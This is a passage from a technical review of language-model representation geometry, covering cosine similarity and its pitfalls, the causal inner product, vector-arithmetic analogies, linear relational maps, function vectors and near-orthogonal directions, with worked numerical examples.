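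The result depends on which vectors go into the mean. Without "Tuesday", the mean would be (11, 1.67), and the cosine of "soup" with "broth" would be −0.55. A mean over thousands of varied tokens is much more stable, but a mean over recipes alone would still give different cosines from a mean over all kinds of text.

The reason to subtract the mean is stronger for unembeddings. Adding the same vector β to every unembedding changes every logit by the same amount, h · β, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. Every uncentred cosine therefore depends on the zero point of the unembeddings, which has no effect on the model's predictions.

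Subtracting the mean does not help when the variance is uneven across coordinates. A coordinate with mean zero and a much larger variance than the others pushes the cosine towards 1 for pairs of vectors where it has the same sign, and towards −1 for pairs where its signs differ.

### One dominant direction in transformers

Uneven variance seems to come largely from attention. In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) compared transformers with state-space models, which also have a residual stream but carry earlier text forward in a fixed-size state instead of using attention. They collected about 500,000 hidden states per model from the transformers Pythia and Falcon and the state-space models Mamba and FalconMamba, all run on educational web text.

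In the transformers, a single direction accounted for a disproportionate share of the variance. The state-space models spread their variance much more evenly across directions, except in the final layers. In Jamba2, which has both attention and state-space layers, the dominant direction's share rose after each attention layer and fell over the state-space layers that followed. This is the clearest evidence that attention is responsible.

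This difference had little effect on how much information the hidden states held. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compressed hidden states to fewer dimensions, restored them to full size, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. As the compression increased, predictions worsened at nearly the same rate in both kinds of model, except that the last layer of the state-space model was much more sensitive to it. They also trained probes for facts such as a person's occupation or a country's capital. Removing the directions with the most variance lowered the probes' accuracy by similar amounts in both kinds of model, so the transformers' dominant direction does not hold an unusual share of these facts.

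They then found the ten nearest neighbours, by cosine, of each of 10,000 tokens in every model. The neighbours overlapped strongly between transformers and state-space models at matching depths. If the dominant direction determined which tokens were close in a transformer, a model without such a direction should have had different neighbours. A ranking of near neighbours therefore seems more trustworthy than the cosines themselves. A cosine of 0.8 can indicate quite different degrees of similarity in Pythia and Mamba.

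### Same scores, different cosines

Training rewards a language model only for its probabilities, which depend on dot products between final hidden states and unembeddings. As with the probe in the last section, we can stretch a coordinate of the hidden state and shrink it in the unembeddings without changing their dot products:

| Hidden state | "hot" | "salty" | Logits | Cosine of "hot" and "salty" |
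|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 7 and 5 | 0.6 |
| (6, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 7 and 5 | 0 |
| (12, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, −1) | 7 and 5 | −0.6 |

The three versions make identical predictions, but "hot" and "salty" are similar in the first, unrelated in the second and nearly opposite in the third.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck et al., 2024) analyses this problem in recommender systems. These systems learn a vector for each user and each item, and use the dot product of the two vectors to predict how much the user will like the item. If the training objective depends only on the predictions, the scale of each coordinate is arbitrary, and so are the cosines between items. If the objective also penalises large numbers, the form of the penalty fixes the scale, and different penalties can lead to different cosines. The proofs cover only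 linear models. Steck et al. expect the same problem or a worse one in deep networks, but did not test this.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem comes from how models are trained, not from cosine similarity itself. If training keeps every vector at length 1, the model's scores are cosines, and the coordinates can no longer be rescaled freely. This is a good defence of cosines for models trained that way, but it does not apply to the unembeddings of an ordinary language model, which can have any length. Rescaling them to length 1 after training does not change their cosines, because the cosine already divides by length.

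Whether the problem arises in a transformer depends on where one takes the vectors from:

- **Unembeddings.** The final normalisation multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. If a model has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, we can multiply one of these scales by four and divide the same coordinate of every unembedding by four. The model's output stays the same, but the cosines between unembeddings change.
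- **The residual stream.** The rotations described in the first section leave both the output and all cosines unchanged. Stretching a single coordinate would generally change the output, because the normalisation steps divide by a number computed from all coordinates. Cosines are therefore on firmer ground here.
- **Queries and keys.** These are the vectors that an attention head compares to set its weights. Yao and colleagues show that in plain dot-product attention one can apply any invertible matrix to the queries and undo it in the keys, which changes their cosines but not the model.

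The last case matters for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory on long texts by using cosines between keys to decide which tokens to discard. Two versions of a model that compute the same function could therefore discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues suggest comparing two keys by the average squared difference between the attention scores they produce, which is the same in all equivalent versions. They do not dispute that KeyDiff works.

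### The causal inner product

If training does not determine the angles between unembeddings, some other principle must. Park and colleagues propose one based on meaning, that causally separable concepts should be orthogonal. Two concepts are causally separable if either can change without the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The change from English to French is not separable from the change from English to Russian, because a word cannot undergo both.

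One could find pairs of words for a large number of concepts and look for a dot product that makes all the separable ones orthogonal, but this would take far too many concepts. Park and colleagues instead do the following:

1. They assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept says nothing about the value of a separable one. Learning that a word is French, for example, does not help to guess whether it refers to a man or a woman.
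2. They compute the covariance matrix C of all the unembeddings, which records how much each coordinate varies over the vocabulary and how the coordinates vary together.
3. They define the causal inner product of two concept directions a and b as

$$\langle a, b\rangle_{\text{causal}} = a^\top C^{-1} b$$

This is the same as whitening the unembeddings and then taking an ordinary dot product. Whitening shifts and stretches a set of vectors so that its mean is zero and its variance is the same in every direction.

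The causal inner product solves the rescaling problem. Suppose that in the first row of the table above, the vocabulary has mean zero, variance 4 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, and no correlation between the two coordinates. The causal inner product of "hot" and "salty" is then (2 × 2)/4 + (1 × −1)/1 = 0. In the third row, the variance of the first coordinate is 0.25, and the result is again (0.5 × 0.5)/0.25 + (1 × −1)/1 = 0.

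The formula also gives the vector that changes a concept when added to the hidden state. If the concept's probe is g, that vector is C⁻¹g. Whitening makes the two vectors the same.

But the principle does not lead to a unique answer, because it leaves d numbers undetermined. Park and colleagues say they have no principled way to choose them. They use the simplest choice, which gives the formula above.

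The researchers tested the method on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, including verb endings, gender and pairs of languages. For each pair of words, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the remaining pair pointed the same way. For every concept except "thing to part", the pairs matched the direction much better than random pairs of words did. The direction from French to Spanish also distinguished French Wikipedia texts from Spanish ones, while the gender direction did not.

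In another test, they added the gender vector to the hidden state after "Long live the". The most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen", and when they added more of the vector, "king" dropped out of the top five. The odds of "King" relative to "king" stayed the same, so the vector did not affect capitalization.

The method needs pairs of single-token words, which limits where it can be used. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024) reports that in most models such words make up less than 1% of the entries in a large multilingual dictionary.

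### Hierarchies and random concepts

Most pairs of the 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, as the theory predicts. In their follow-up on categories, Park et al. extended the prediction to hierarchies. If "mammal" is a kind of "animal", the vector for "mammal" should be the vector for "animal" plus an orthogonal part that distinguishes mammals from other animals:

$$v_{\text{animal}} \cdot (v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

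The difference between "mammal" and "bird" should also be orthogonal to "animal", so making a text more about animals would not favour mammals over birds. The measurements matched these predictions.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha and colleagues raise the same objection to these measurements as to the polytopes. They reran the code with three changes:

- They replaced animals with emotions. "Joy" came out orthogonal to "sadness", though they expected opposites to have a negative cosine.
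- They used five nonsense categories, each with around a hundred unrelated objects. These showed the same orthogonality.
- They replaced the trained unembeddings with random ones, and the pattern remained.

The first result is the weakest of the three, because words for opposite emotions occur in similar contexts, so it is not obvious what their cosine should be. The other two are hard to rebut, because a pattern that appears for meaningless categories and in an untrained matrix can't be evidence of what the model learned.

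They also explain why this happens. If the vocabulary were no larger than the width, whitening could make all token vectors exactly orthogonal. With six such tokens, a to f, whose vectors have length 1, we could call the first three "bleggs" and use the average of their vectors as the vector for "blegg". The dot product of this average with a is 1/3, and its dot product with itself is also 1/3, so it is orthogonal to the difference between a and the average. The equation for mammals and animals therefore also holds for a made-up category.

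Real vocabularies have more tokens than the vectors have dimensions, so the result is only approximate. But this model's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, and even random vectors of that size have cosines of only about 0.022 in magnitude.

Park et al. added a control in which a random vector r replaced "animal". The cosine was then far from zero, which seemed to show that the hierarchy mattered, but Lee and colleagues point out that arithmetic also explains this result. In high dimensions the dot product of "mammal" with r is close to zero, so r · (v_mammal − r) is close to −|r|², which is nonzero for any random vector.

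Given this objection, near-orthogonality no longer counts as evidence, but other results from the first study still do. Random vectors would not explain why the differences between paired words point the same way for one concept, or why a direction computed from word pairs separates French texts from Spanish ones. The exceptions to orthogonality are more ambiguous. Related concepts, such as different verb endings, had clearly nonzero inner products, but the differences between "walk" and "walked" and between "walk" and "walking" both include the vector for "walk", which would produce some similarity even if all token vectors were random.

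A better test of the causal inner product is whether it helps with a task. Acharya and colleagues used it to transfer concept directions from one language to another in 17 models and four language pairs. They whitened the vectors of both languages, found the rotation that best matched them, and compared the results with those of a rotation fitted without whitening. As a control, they repeated this with a fake covariance matrix with the same variances as the real one but along random directions. Whitening with the real matrix beat the unwhitened method in 50.3% of cases and whitening with the fake one did so in 51.0%, so the real matrix's directions contributed nothing measurable to this task.

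*When Language Representations Interact* studies 28 pairs of languages in three models and finds that language concepts are largely separable under the causal inner product. Without the same control, a comparison to random concepts, this result can't show that the separation is learned.

### Distance along a curve

A cosine can also say how far apart two values of the same feature are, such as two years or two colours. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, prove when this works. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between them. For dates, this could be the number of days from one to the other around the yearly cycle. The proof needs two assumptions:

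- Each value corresponds to exactly one direction, and the direction changes continuously with the value.
- For values that are close together, the cosine depends only on the distance between them and falls as the distance grows.

Let δ be a small distance between two values. The second assumption then means that the cosine is about 1 − cδ² for some constant c, which is the same everywhere on the curve. For two vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 − 2 cos θ, or 2cδ² here. The step from one vector to the next therefore has length √(2c) × δ. Adding up many small steps gives

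$$\text{length along the curve} = \sqrt{2c} \times \text{distance between the values}$$

The path between two values has to follow the curve they lie on. If dates lay on a circle of radius 1, the path from January to July would be π, or about 3.14, and the straight line between them would be 2. The path from January to April would be half as long, at 1.57, but the straight line would only shrink to 1.41. A chain of cosines between neighbouring values therefore gives the distance along the curve more reliably than a single cosine between distant values.

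Modell and colleagues tested this on years of the twentieth century in the smallest GPT-2, and on colours and dates in an OpenAI text embedding model. They linked each vector to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest path through these links. The years lay along the curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99.

The distances did not match the calendar, however, because recent years were farther apart than earlier ones. The correlation reached 0.99 when Modell and colleagues replaced each year with the logarithm of 2019, the year GPT-2 came out, minus that year. On this scale, the gap from 1990 to 1999 is nearly five times the gap from 1900 to 1909. They chose the scale after calendar spacing had failed to fit, so the good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. The yearly cycle reached a correlation of 0.97 without such a change.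 The evidence for colours was weaker.

These tests used only part of each hidden state. For the years, a sparse autoencoder first separated the feature from the rest of the vector. For dates and colours, the researchers kept only the few directions with the most variation, and they report that the dropped directions often had clear structure too. The cosine between two whole hidden states depends on both the distance between the two years and every other difference between the two texts.

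## Vector arithmetic and analogy

The best-known claim about word vectors is that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". This is a case of the parallelogram rule. To solve "a is to b as c is to what", one takes the offset from a to b, adds it to c, and picks the word closest to the result:

$$\text{answer} = \text{the word closest to } b - a + c$$

If the fit is perfect, the four words form a parallelogram. Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed the rule in 1973 as a model of how people solve analogies (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*).

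### The rule in two dimensions

Suppose "man" is at (2, 1), "woman" at (2, 3) and "king" at (6, 2). The offset from "man" to "woman" is (0, 2). Adding it to "king" gives (6, 4), so the rule's answer is the word closest to that point.

| Word | Vector | Distance from (6, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| queen | (7, 4) | 1 |
| king | (6, 2) | 2 |
| duchess | (4, 5) | 2.2 |
| prince | (5, 1) | 3.2 |
| woman | (2, 3) | 4.1 |
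| man | (2, 1) | 5 |

"Queen" wins, although its own offset from "king" is (1, 2) and not (0, 2). The rule misses the right answer by exactly the difference between the two offsets, which here has length 1. For the rule to succeed, the two pairs must share roughly the same offset, and no other word may be closer to the target than the answer is. (A vector that all words share, the cause of anisotropy discussed in the last section, has no effect on these distances.)

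The wrong answer most likely to be chosen is usually c itself, because its distance from the target is only the length of the offset. If both offsets have the same length, the correct answer is closer to the target than c is only when the angle between the offsets is less than 60 degrees.

Some relations can't have a shared offset. Spanish is the official language of both Argentina and Chile, so if one offset led from each country to "Spanish", the two countries would need identical vectors. The rule therefore suits one-to-one relations, such as countries and capitals, better than relations in which many things share an answer.

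### Early successes and what they hid

The first results came from static embeddings, which give each word a single vector regardless of context. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), which introduced the word2vec method, reported that Paris − France + Italy gives Rome. Its examples also include failures, such as 300-dimensional vectors that gave "big" is to "bigger" as "small" is to "larger" instead of "smaller". Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs instead of using one pair raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, which suggests that the offset of any single pair contains a lot besides the relation.

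GloVe, a 2014 method that computes word vectors from how often words occur near each other, reached 75% accuracy on one analogy test. Lee and colleagues report that its accuracy fell below 30% on the larger and broader Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS).

The usual tests do not allow a, b or c as answers, and even the successes depend on this rule. Linzen showed in 2016 that the target vector often lies closest to one of these three words. In those cases, the expected answer comes first only because the test excludes them.

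A made-up example shows how excluding the input words can hide the lack of a shared direction. Suppose "apple" is at (1, 4), "apples" at (1, 5), "car" at (6, 1), "cars" at (7, 1) and "truck" at (8, 3). The two plural offsets are at right angles, so the vectors share no plural direction. The target for "apple is to apples as car is to what" is (6, 2). The closest word is "car", at a distance of 1, followed by "cars" at 1.4 and "truck" at 2.2. With "car" excluded, the rule correctly picks "cars", but only because "cars" is the nearest neighbour of "car".

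In 2017, Rogers, Drozd and Li found that the similarity among the three input words predicts whether vector arithmetic gives the expected answer better than the relation itself does. Geometry may explain this. The target vector, b − a + c, is as far from c as b is from a, and as far from b as c is from a. If the three inputs are close together, the target is close to all of them, and an answer that resembles c is likely to be nearby too. A high score on an analogy test is therefore weak evidence of shared offsets unless vector arithmetic also beats simply picking the nearest neighbour of c.

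### Why offsets arise

Averaging over ten pairs helps, which suggests that some relations have a shared offset. Word2vec and GloVe aren't trained on analogies and learn only from which words occur near each other, so the explanation for these offsets must lie in those statistics.

Let M(w, x) be the number of times more often than chance that words w and x occur together:

$$M(w, x) = \frac{P(w, x)}{P(w)\,P(x)}$$

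An older explanation assumes that for every word x in the vocabulary,

$$\frac{P(x \mid \text{king})}{P(x \mid \text{queen})} \approx \frac{P(x \mid \text{man})}{P(x \mid \text{woman})}$$

The ratio of how often "beard" appears near "king" to how often it appears near "queen" would be the same as its ratio for "man" and "woman". For "throne", the ratio would be close to 1 for both pairs. Jiang and colleagues' first argument, described earlier, makes a similar assumption about matching odds. Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences, so if each word's vector were its list of ln M values with all V words, "king" minus "queen" would equal "man" minus "woman".

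That leaves open why the ratios should match, and why the pattern survives when a method compresses V numbers to a few hundred. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive both from a simple model of language. In its simplest version, the derivation goes as follows:

1. Each word is a list of m yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, with the value +1 or −1 for each. Every combination of attributes is a word, so there are 2^m words, all equally common.
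2. Each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. If two words have the same value of attribute i, this multiplies M by 1 + s_i. If they have different values, it multiplies M by 1 − s_i. The number s_i, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the attribute.
3. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. With w_i and x_i for the attribute values of the two words,

$$\ln M(w, x) = \text{constant} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \gamma_i\, w_i x_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+s_i}{1-s_i}$$

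4. Apart from the constant, this sum is a dot product of two vectors with m coordinates each. Coordinate i of word w is √γ_i × w_i.
5. Switching one attribute changes one coordinate by 2√γ_i, whatever the word's other attributes are. All pairs of words that differ only in that attribute therefore have the same offset.

With two attributes, royal (s = 0.8) and female (s = 0.6), there are four words. "King" and "queen" are both royal but differ in gender, so M is 1.8 × 0.4 = 0.72. The full table of M is:

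| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 2.88 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| queen | 0.72 | 2.88 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| man | 0.32 | 0.08 | 2.88 | 0.72 |
| woman | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 2.88 |

Dividing the row for "king" by the row for "queen" gives 4, ¼, 4 and ¼, and dividing "man" by "woman" gives the same four numbers. The vectors from step 4 are (1.05, −0.83) for "king", (1.05, 0.83) for "queen", (−1.05, −0.83) for "man" and (−1.05, 0.83) for "woman". These points are the corners of a rectangle, and king − man + woman equals the vector for "queen".

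The logarithm is essential because the two differences are not equal without it. In the raw table, "king" minus "queen" is (2.16, −2.16, 0.24, −0.24), while "man" minus "woman" is (0.24, −0.24, 2.16, −2.16). The raw table also contains patterns for products of attributes, such as royal times female, which keep the four words from forming a parallelogram. Vectors with few dimensions leave out most of these patterns. Adding dimensions brings them in, which can make analogies built from the raw table worse.

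With the logarithm, m + 1 dimensions are enough to represent everything in the table. In simulations with eight attributes (256 words), vectors with eight or more dimensions solved every analogy. The result also holds if some attribute values are rarer than others. On Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, Korchinski and colleagues found that vectors from the logarithm were more accurate than vectors from the raw table, and their accuracy levelled off as dimensions were added.

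The model explains a puzzling earlier finding that analogies still work after all co-occurrences of pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "actor" and "actress" are deleted. Gender affects how "king" occurs with every other word, so the number for "king" with "queen" is one of thousands that carry the same information. Korchinski and colleagues set the Wikipedia counts for such pairs to zero and lost very little accuracy. In simulations with twelve attributes, they kept only 15% of the words and added noise, and the analogies still worked.

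Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that the model greatly simplifies real language. A word such as "bank" has two sets of attributes, and some attributes only make sense for words that have certain other attributes. The model is better at explaining why the rule can work than why it fails on most of BATS. If most relations in BATS behaved like independent attributes, GloVe should have scored far above 30%.

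### Turning a country into its capital

The parallelogram rule works less well on a transformer's token embeddings, and in one model "queen" appears only within the top 40 candidates. But each layer adds a vector to the hidden state, so a transformer could apply an offset as part of its computation.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found an example of vector arithmetic in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. They gave the model one solved question about a capital and then asked for the capital of Poland. After each layer, they applied the unembedding to the hidden state at the last position to find which token would have the highest logit if the model stopped there. The top token was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18, then "Warsaw" from layer 19 to the end. The feed-forward step of layer 19 made this change by adding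 a vector to the hidden state.

If that vector is an offset from countries to capitals, it should also work for other countries. To test this, the researchers wrote prompts that mention a country among random words, with no hint that capitals matter. One prompt repeated "table mug free China" several times. They then replaced the outputs of the last few feed-forward steps with the vector from the Poland example. They did the same with vectors for capitalising a word and for putting a verb in the past tense.

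| Relation | Right word came first |
|---|---|
| Capitalising a word | 53.5% |
| Country to capital | 21.3% |
| Present to past tense | 7.8% |

The average rank of the right capital rose from about 10th to 3rd. The capital-city vector had no real effect in 37% of cases, which Merullo and colleagues attribute to those countries appearing rarely in the training data. The vector sometimes produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Subtracting the capitalisation vector made words lower-case, as expected of an offset.

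These success rates are low for a claim about how the model works. But each vector came from a single example and had to work in a meaningless context, and even 21% is far more than an arbitrary vector should achieve under those conditions. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the same procedure worked well for capitalising words but only weakly for naming capital cities and forming past tenses.

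The pattern in which the model's top token is first the country and then the answer appeared only for one-to-one relations. It did not appear when the model had to give a person's nationality, a country's language or the kind of animal an anaconda is. Static embeddings also have no shared offset for these relations. Plurals are one-to-one, but the pattern appeared for them only some of the time.

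The feed-forward steps seem to matter mainly when the model must recall the answer from training. In BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, removing 24 of these steps cut accuracy on a task by 73% when the answer needed a capital letter that the prompt did not show. When the model could copy the answer from the prompt, accuracy fell by 17%.

### From offsets to linear maps

Opposites cannot share an offset either. If adding v to "big" gave "small", adding v to "small" would have to give "big". Adding v twice to "big" would then give "big" again, so v would be zero.

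A more flexible rule multiplies the vector by a matrix before adding an offset:

$$o \approx W s + b$$

Here s is the hidden state at the subject, such as "Miles Davis", in a middle layer, and o is the final hidden state from which the model predicts the object, such as "trumpet". The parallelogram rule is the special case of this affine map in which W leaves every vector unchanged. If "big" is at (3, 1) and "small" is at (−3, 1), a matrix that reverses the sign of the first coordinate turns each into the other, which no single offset can do.

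In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) looked for such maps for 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J. They built each map by measuring how small changes in s change o while the model runs, averaged over eight examples per relation, rather than by training it to give the right answers. For 48% of the relations, the map predicted the same next token as the model for most subjects. Adding a fixed offset to s did clearly worse, so relations inside a transformer are often linear without fitting the parallelogram pattern, which requires a fixed offset.

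The map failed for other relations, even though Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that the model knew. The explanation mentioned earlier, that the two terms must occur together often enough in the training text, comes from *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied 24 factual relations in GPT-J and two sizes of the open model OLMo. They searched about 2 trillion tokens of OLMo's public training text for sequences that contain both the subject and the object of a fact.

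To score each map, they used it to edit the subject's hidden state. If the model should say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, the inverse of the map gives the necessary change to s. The score is the share of such edits that work. Its correlation with the average number of co-occurrences was 0.82, higher than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). The average score passed 0.9 at these frequencies:

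| Model | Co-occurrences per fact, on average |
|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo 1B | about 4,000 |

The threshold did not depend on the stage of training. Relations whose terms had appeared together often enough already had good maps after 41 billion tokens, 2% of the total. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to be sure.

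Models also answer questions about frequent facts more accurately, so frequency might matter only because it raises accuracy. The two are hard to separate because the map's score also correlated with accuracy (0.74). The best evidence against this explanation comes from the relation between stars and their constellations, which occurred together only 21 times on average. OLMo 7B answered 84% of these questions correctly after five examples, but only 44% of the edits worked, so the model must have some other way to recall these facts.

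Two further studies suggest that some failures come from the method. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia, 2025) adapted the relations in BATS, the test on which GloVe did poorly. For word forms such as plurals, multiplying by the matrix W without adding an offset matched the model's output 90% of the time. Here the matrix represents the relation, whereas the parallelogram rule represents it with an offset.

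*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained its maps on many more examples per relation and scored them by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right token comes first, ½ if it comes second, and so on. Average scores for new subjects ranged from 0.44 for films to 0.69 for people, compared with a chance score close to zero. These maps are a kind of linear probe, so they don't show whether the model itself retrieves the answer this way.

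### Function vectors

A transformer can also use a single added vector to find opposites, although no offset can represent them. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, studied in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. After "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", for instance, it continues with "small". They looked for a vector that represents the task itself:

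1. They ran the model on many prompts for one task and averaged the output of each attention head at the last token.
2. They ran it again on prompts whose answers they had shuffled, so that the examples no longer showed the task. In each run, they replaced one head's output with its average from step 1.
3. They picked the heads that raised the probability of the right answer most, averaged over all tasks. In GPT-J these were 10 of 448 heads.
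4. They added up the average outputs of these heads for the task. The result, the function vector, has d coordinates like any hidden state.

They then added the function vector to the hidden state at the last token, about a third of the way through the model. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks: opposites, capital letters, capital cities, French translations, past tenses and plurals. It covers only words that the model got right when given ten examples.

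| Model | Input word alone | With function vector | Shuffled examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

On 34 other tasks, when the prompt contained only the input word, the function vector raised accuracy to 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for the large Llama 2. The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued the phrase "When I think of x, I usually", the vector for opposites raised the rate at which it gave the opposite of x from 0% to 61%.

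The same vector turns "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", so it can't be an offset between the two words. It must instead cause later layers to carry out the task. Two other results support this. First, adding the vector in the last layers has almost no effect, although an offset between words should still work there. Second, the words the vector promotes don't fully explain its effect. The researchers built another vector that gives nearly the same probabilities to the top 100 tokens after unembedding, but it reached only 4.8% accuracy on opposites in GPT-J, compared with 48.2% for the original.

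By contrast, the vector for capitals in GPT-2 Medium has its main effect in late layers and little effect in early ones. Transformers therefore seem to use added vectors in at least two ways, as offsets that move one word's vector to another's and as signals of which task to do.

Todd and colleagues also applied the parallelogram rule to the tasks themselves. Given a list of countries, one task is to copy the first country, another to copy the last, and a third to give the capital of the first. The vector for giving the capital of the last country should then be

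$$v_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{last, copy}} + v_{\text{first, capital}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

In GPT-J this sometimes worked better than the function vector for the combined task, and even better than ten examples:

| Task on the last item of a list | Ten examples | Its own function vector | Sum of three others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise the first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Give the capital city | 32% | 15% | 60% |
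| Give the plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

In some tasks, choosing a word and transforming it appear to be separate enough that their vectors can be added, but this does not hold for translation.

*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a related method, which Hendel and colleagues published at the same time, that takes the vector directly from the residual stream instead of from selected heads. When Todd and colleagues tried a version of this on GPT-J with the input word alone, average accuracy on the six tasks rose only from 5.5% to 9.5%, so most of the benefit came from selecting the heads.

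### Parallelograms and good analogies

The parallelogram rule began as a theory of human thought, but it has done poorly as one. In 2020, Peterson and colleagues compared it with people's answers to analogy problems and found that ranking words only by their similarity to c, ignoring a and b, predicted the full range of answers better. Liu and colleagues ask whether this result counts against the rule or only shows that people often produce weak analogies.

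Researchers gave the same 846 analogy problems to six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and asked 390 people to rate the answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Five of the six models' answers got higher average ratings than people's answers did, by between 0.08 and 0.18 points. The researchers used GloVe word vectors to measure how closely the offset from c to each answer matched the offset from a to b. The models' advantage was greater on problems where their answers matched that offset more closely than people's did. The advantage was slightly smaller where the models' answers were more similar to c.

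This is reasonable evidence that the parallelogram captures part of what makes an analogy good because, unlike the early tests, it separates the relation from mere similarity. But the effect is small. The correlation between an answer's closeness to b − a + c and its rating was 0.16, and rose to 0.24 after Liu and colleagues adjusted the GloVe vectors to fit parallelograms better. The models' advantage also came from giving fewer weak answers. When the researchers compared only the most common answer to each problem, no model did significantly better than people.

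The rule has mixed success at predicting the answers people and models give. Without the adjustment, its top 33 candidates include more of the human answers than the 33 candidates most similar to c. For language models' answers, the rule does better than similarity to c for about the first 80 candidates. Further down the list, similarity to c does better for both people and models.

The study gives little evidence that language models solve analogies with parallelograms, although its title could suggest that they do. A good parallelogram fit in GloVe predicted human ratings with a standardised coefficient of 0.19. When the researchers repeated the analysis with hidden states from the four open models, the coefficients were between 0.03 and 0.09. The results support a theory of which analogies people find good, as measured in GloVe rather than in the models' own vectors.

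### Rotations instead of offsets

The argument about opposites applies to any relation that leads back to its starting point when repeated enough times, such as "the next day". The circle of weekdays described earlier solves this problem with a rotation.

Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, propose rotations for a wider range of changes. They studied negating a sentence, making it conditional and making it more polite. They used three embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector. They treat every vector as having length 1, which places the vectors on a sphere. Adding an offset would generally move a vector off that sphere.

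Their method, RISE, rotates each original sentence's vector to a fixed reference direction. It applies the same rotation to the step from the original to the changed sentence, measured along the sphere, and averages the rotated steps over many pairs. To change a new sentence, it rotates the average step back to that sentence's position and moves the vector along it. Unlike a fixed offset, the step's direction depends on where the sentence's vector lies on the sphere.

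Across seven languages, the average cosine between the predicted and the actual vector was 0.79 for negation, 0.78 for conditionals and 0.76 for politeness. The researchers compared RISE with two other methods. One uses the average difference between the vectors, adapted to stay on the sphere. The other, called Procrustes, fits a single rotation for all sentences. The English tests used two existing sets of sentence pairs, BLiMP for grammar and SICK for meaning.

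| Method | BLiMP | SICK | From one language to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.89 |
| Average difference | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.72 to 0.91 |
| Procrustes | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.25 to 0.62 |

The comparison gives no reason to prefer rotations to offsets for these changes, although Freenor and Alvarez conclude that methods suited to the sphere work better than linear ones. The average difference, which is the closest of the three methods to an offset, does as well as RISE, and the method that fails is itself a rotation. The cosines are also hard to interpret on their own. A sentence and its negation share most of their words and often have similar vectors, so a method that predicted no change could still score well. The parallelogram rule often returns one of its own inputs for the same reason.

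## How many near-orthogonal directions fit in d dimensions

At most d directions in d dimensions can be mutually perpendicular, but more can fit if every pair may overlap slightly. Two directions are near-orthogonal if their cosine similarity is between −ε and ε, for some small ε chosen in advance. The maximum number of near-orthogonal directions, m, depends on d and ε, counting a vector and its negative as one direction.

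*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) represents red, green and blue in the plane by the vectors (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which are 120 degrees apart. Every pair has a cosine of −½, so three directions fit in two dimensions if ε is ½. This is a large overlap for one extra direction. In thousands of dimensions, extra directions require much less overlap.

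### Choosing directions at random

The simplest way to get many near-orthogonal directions is to pick them at random. The University of Washington's *521 lecture 7* does this with vectors whose coordinates are all +1/√d or −1/√d, with a coin toss for each sign. With the constants filled in, the argument goes as follows:

1. Each vector has length 1, so the cosine of two vectors is their dot product. This is a sum of d terms, each equally likely to be +1/d or −1/d.
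2. Most of these terms cancel. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, gives

$$P(|\cos\theta| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$$

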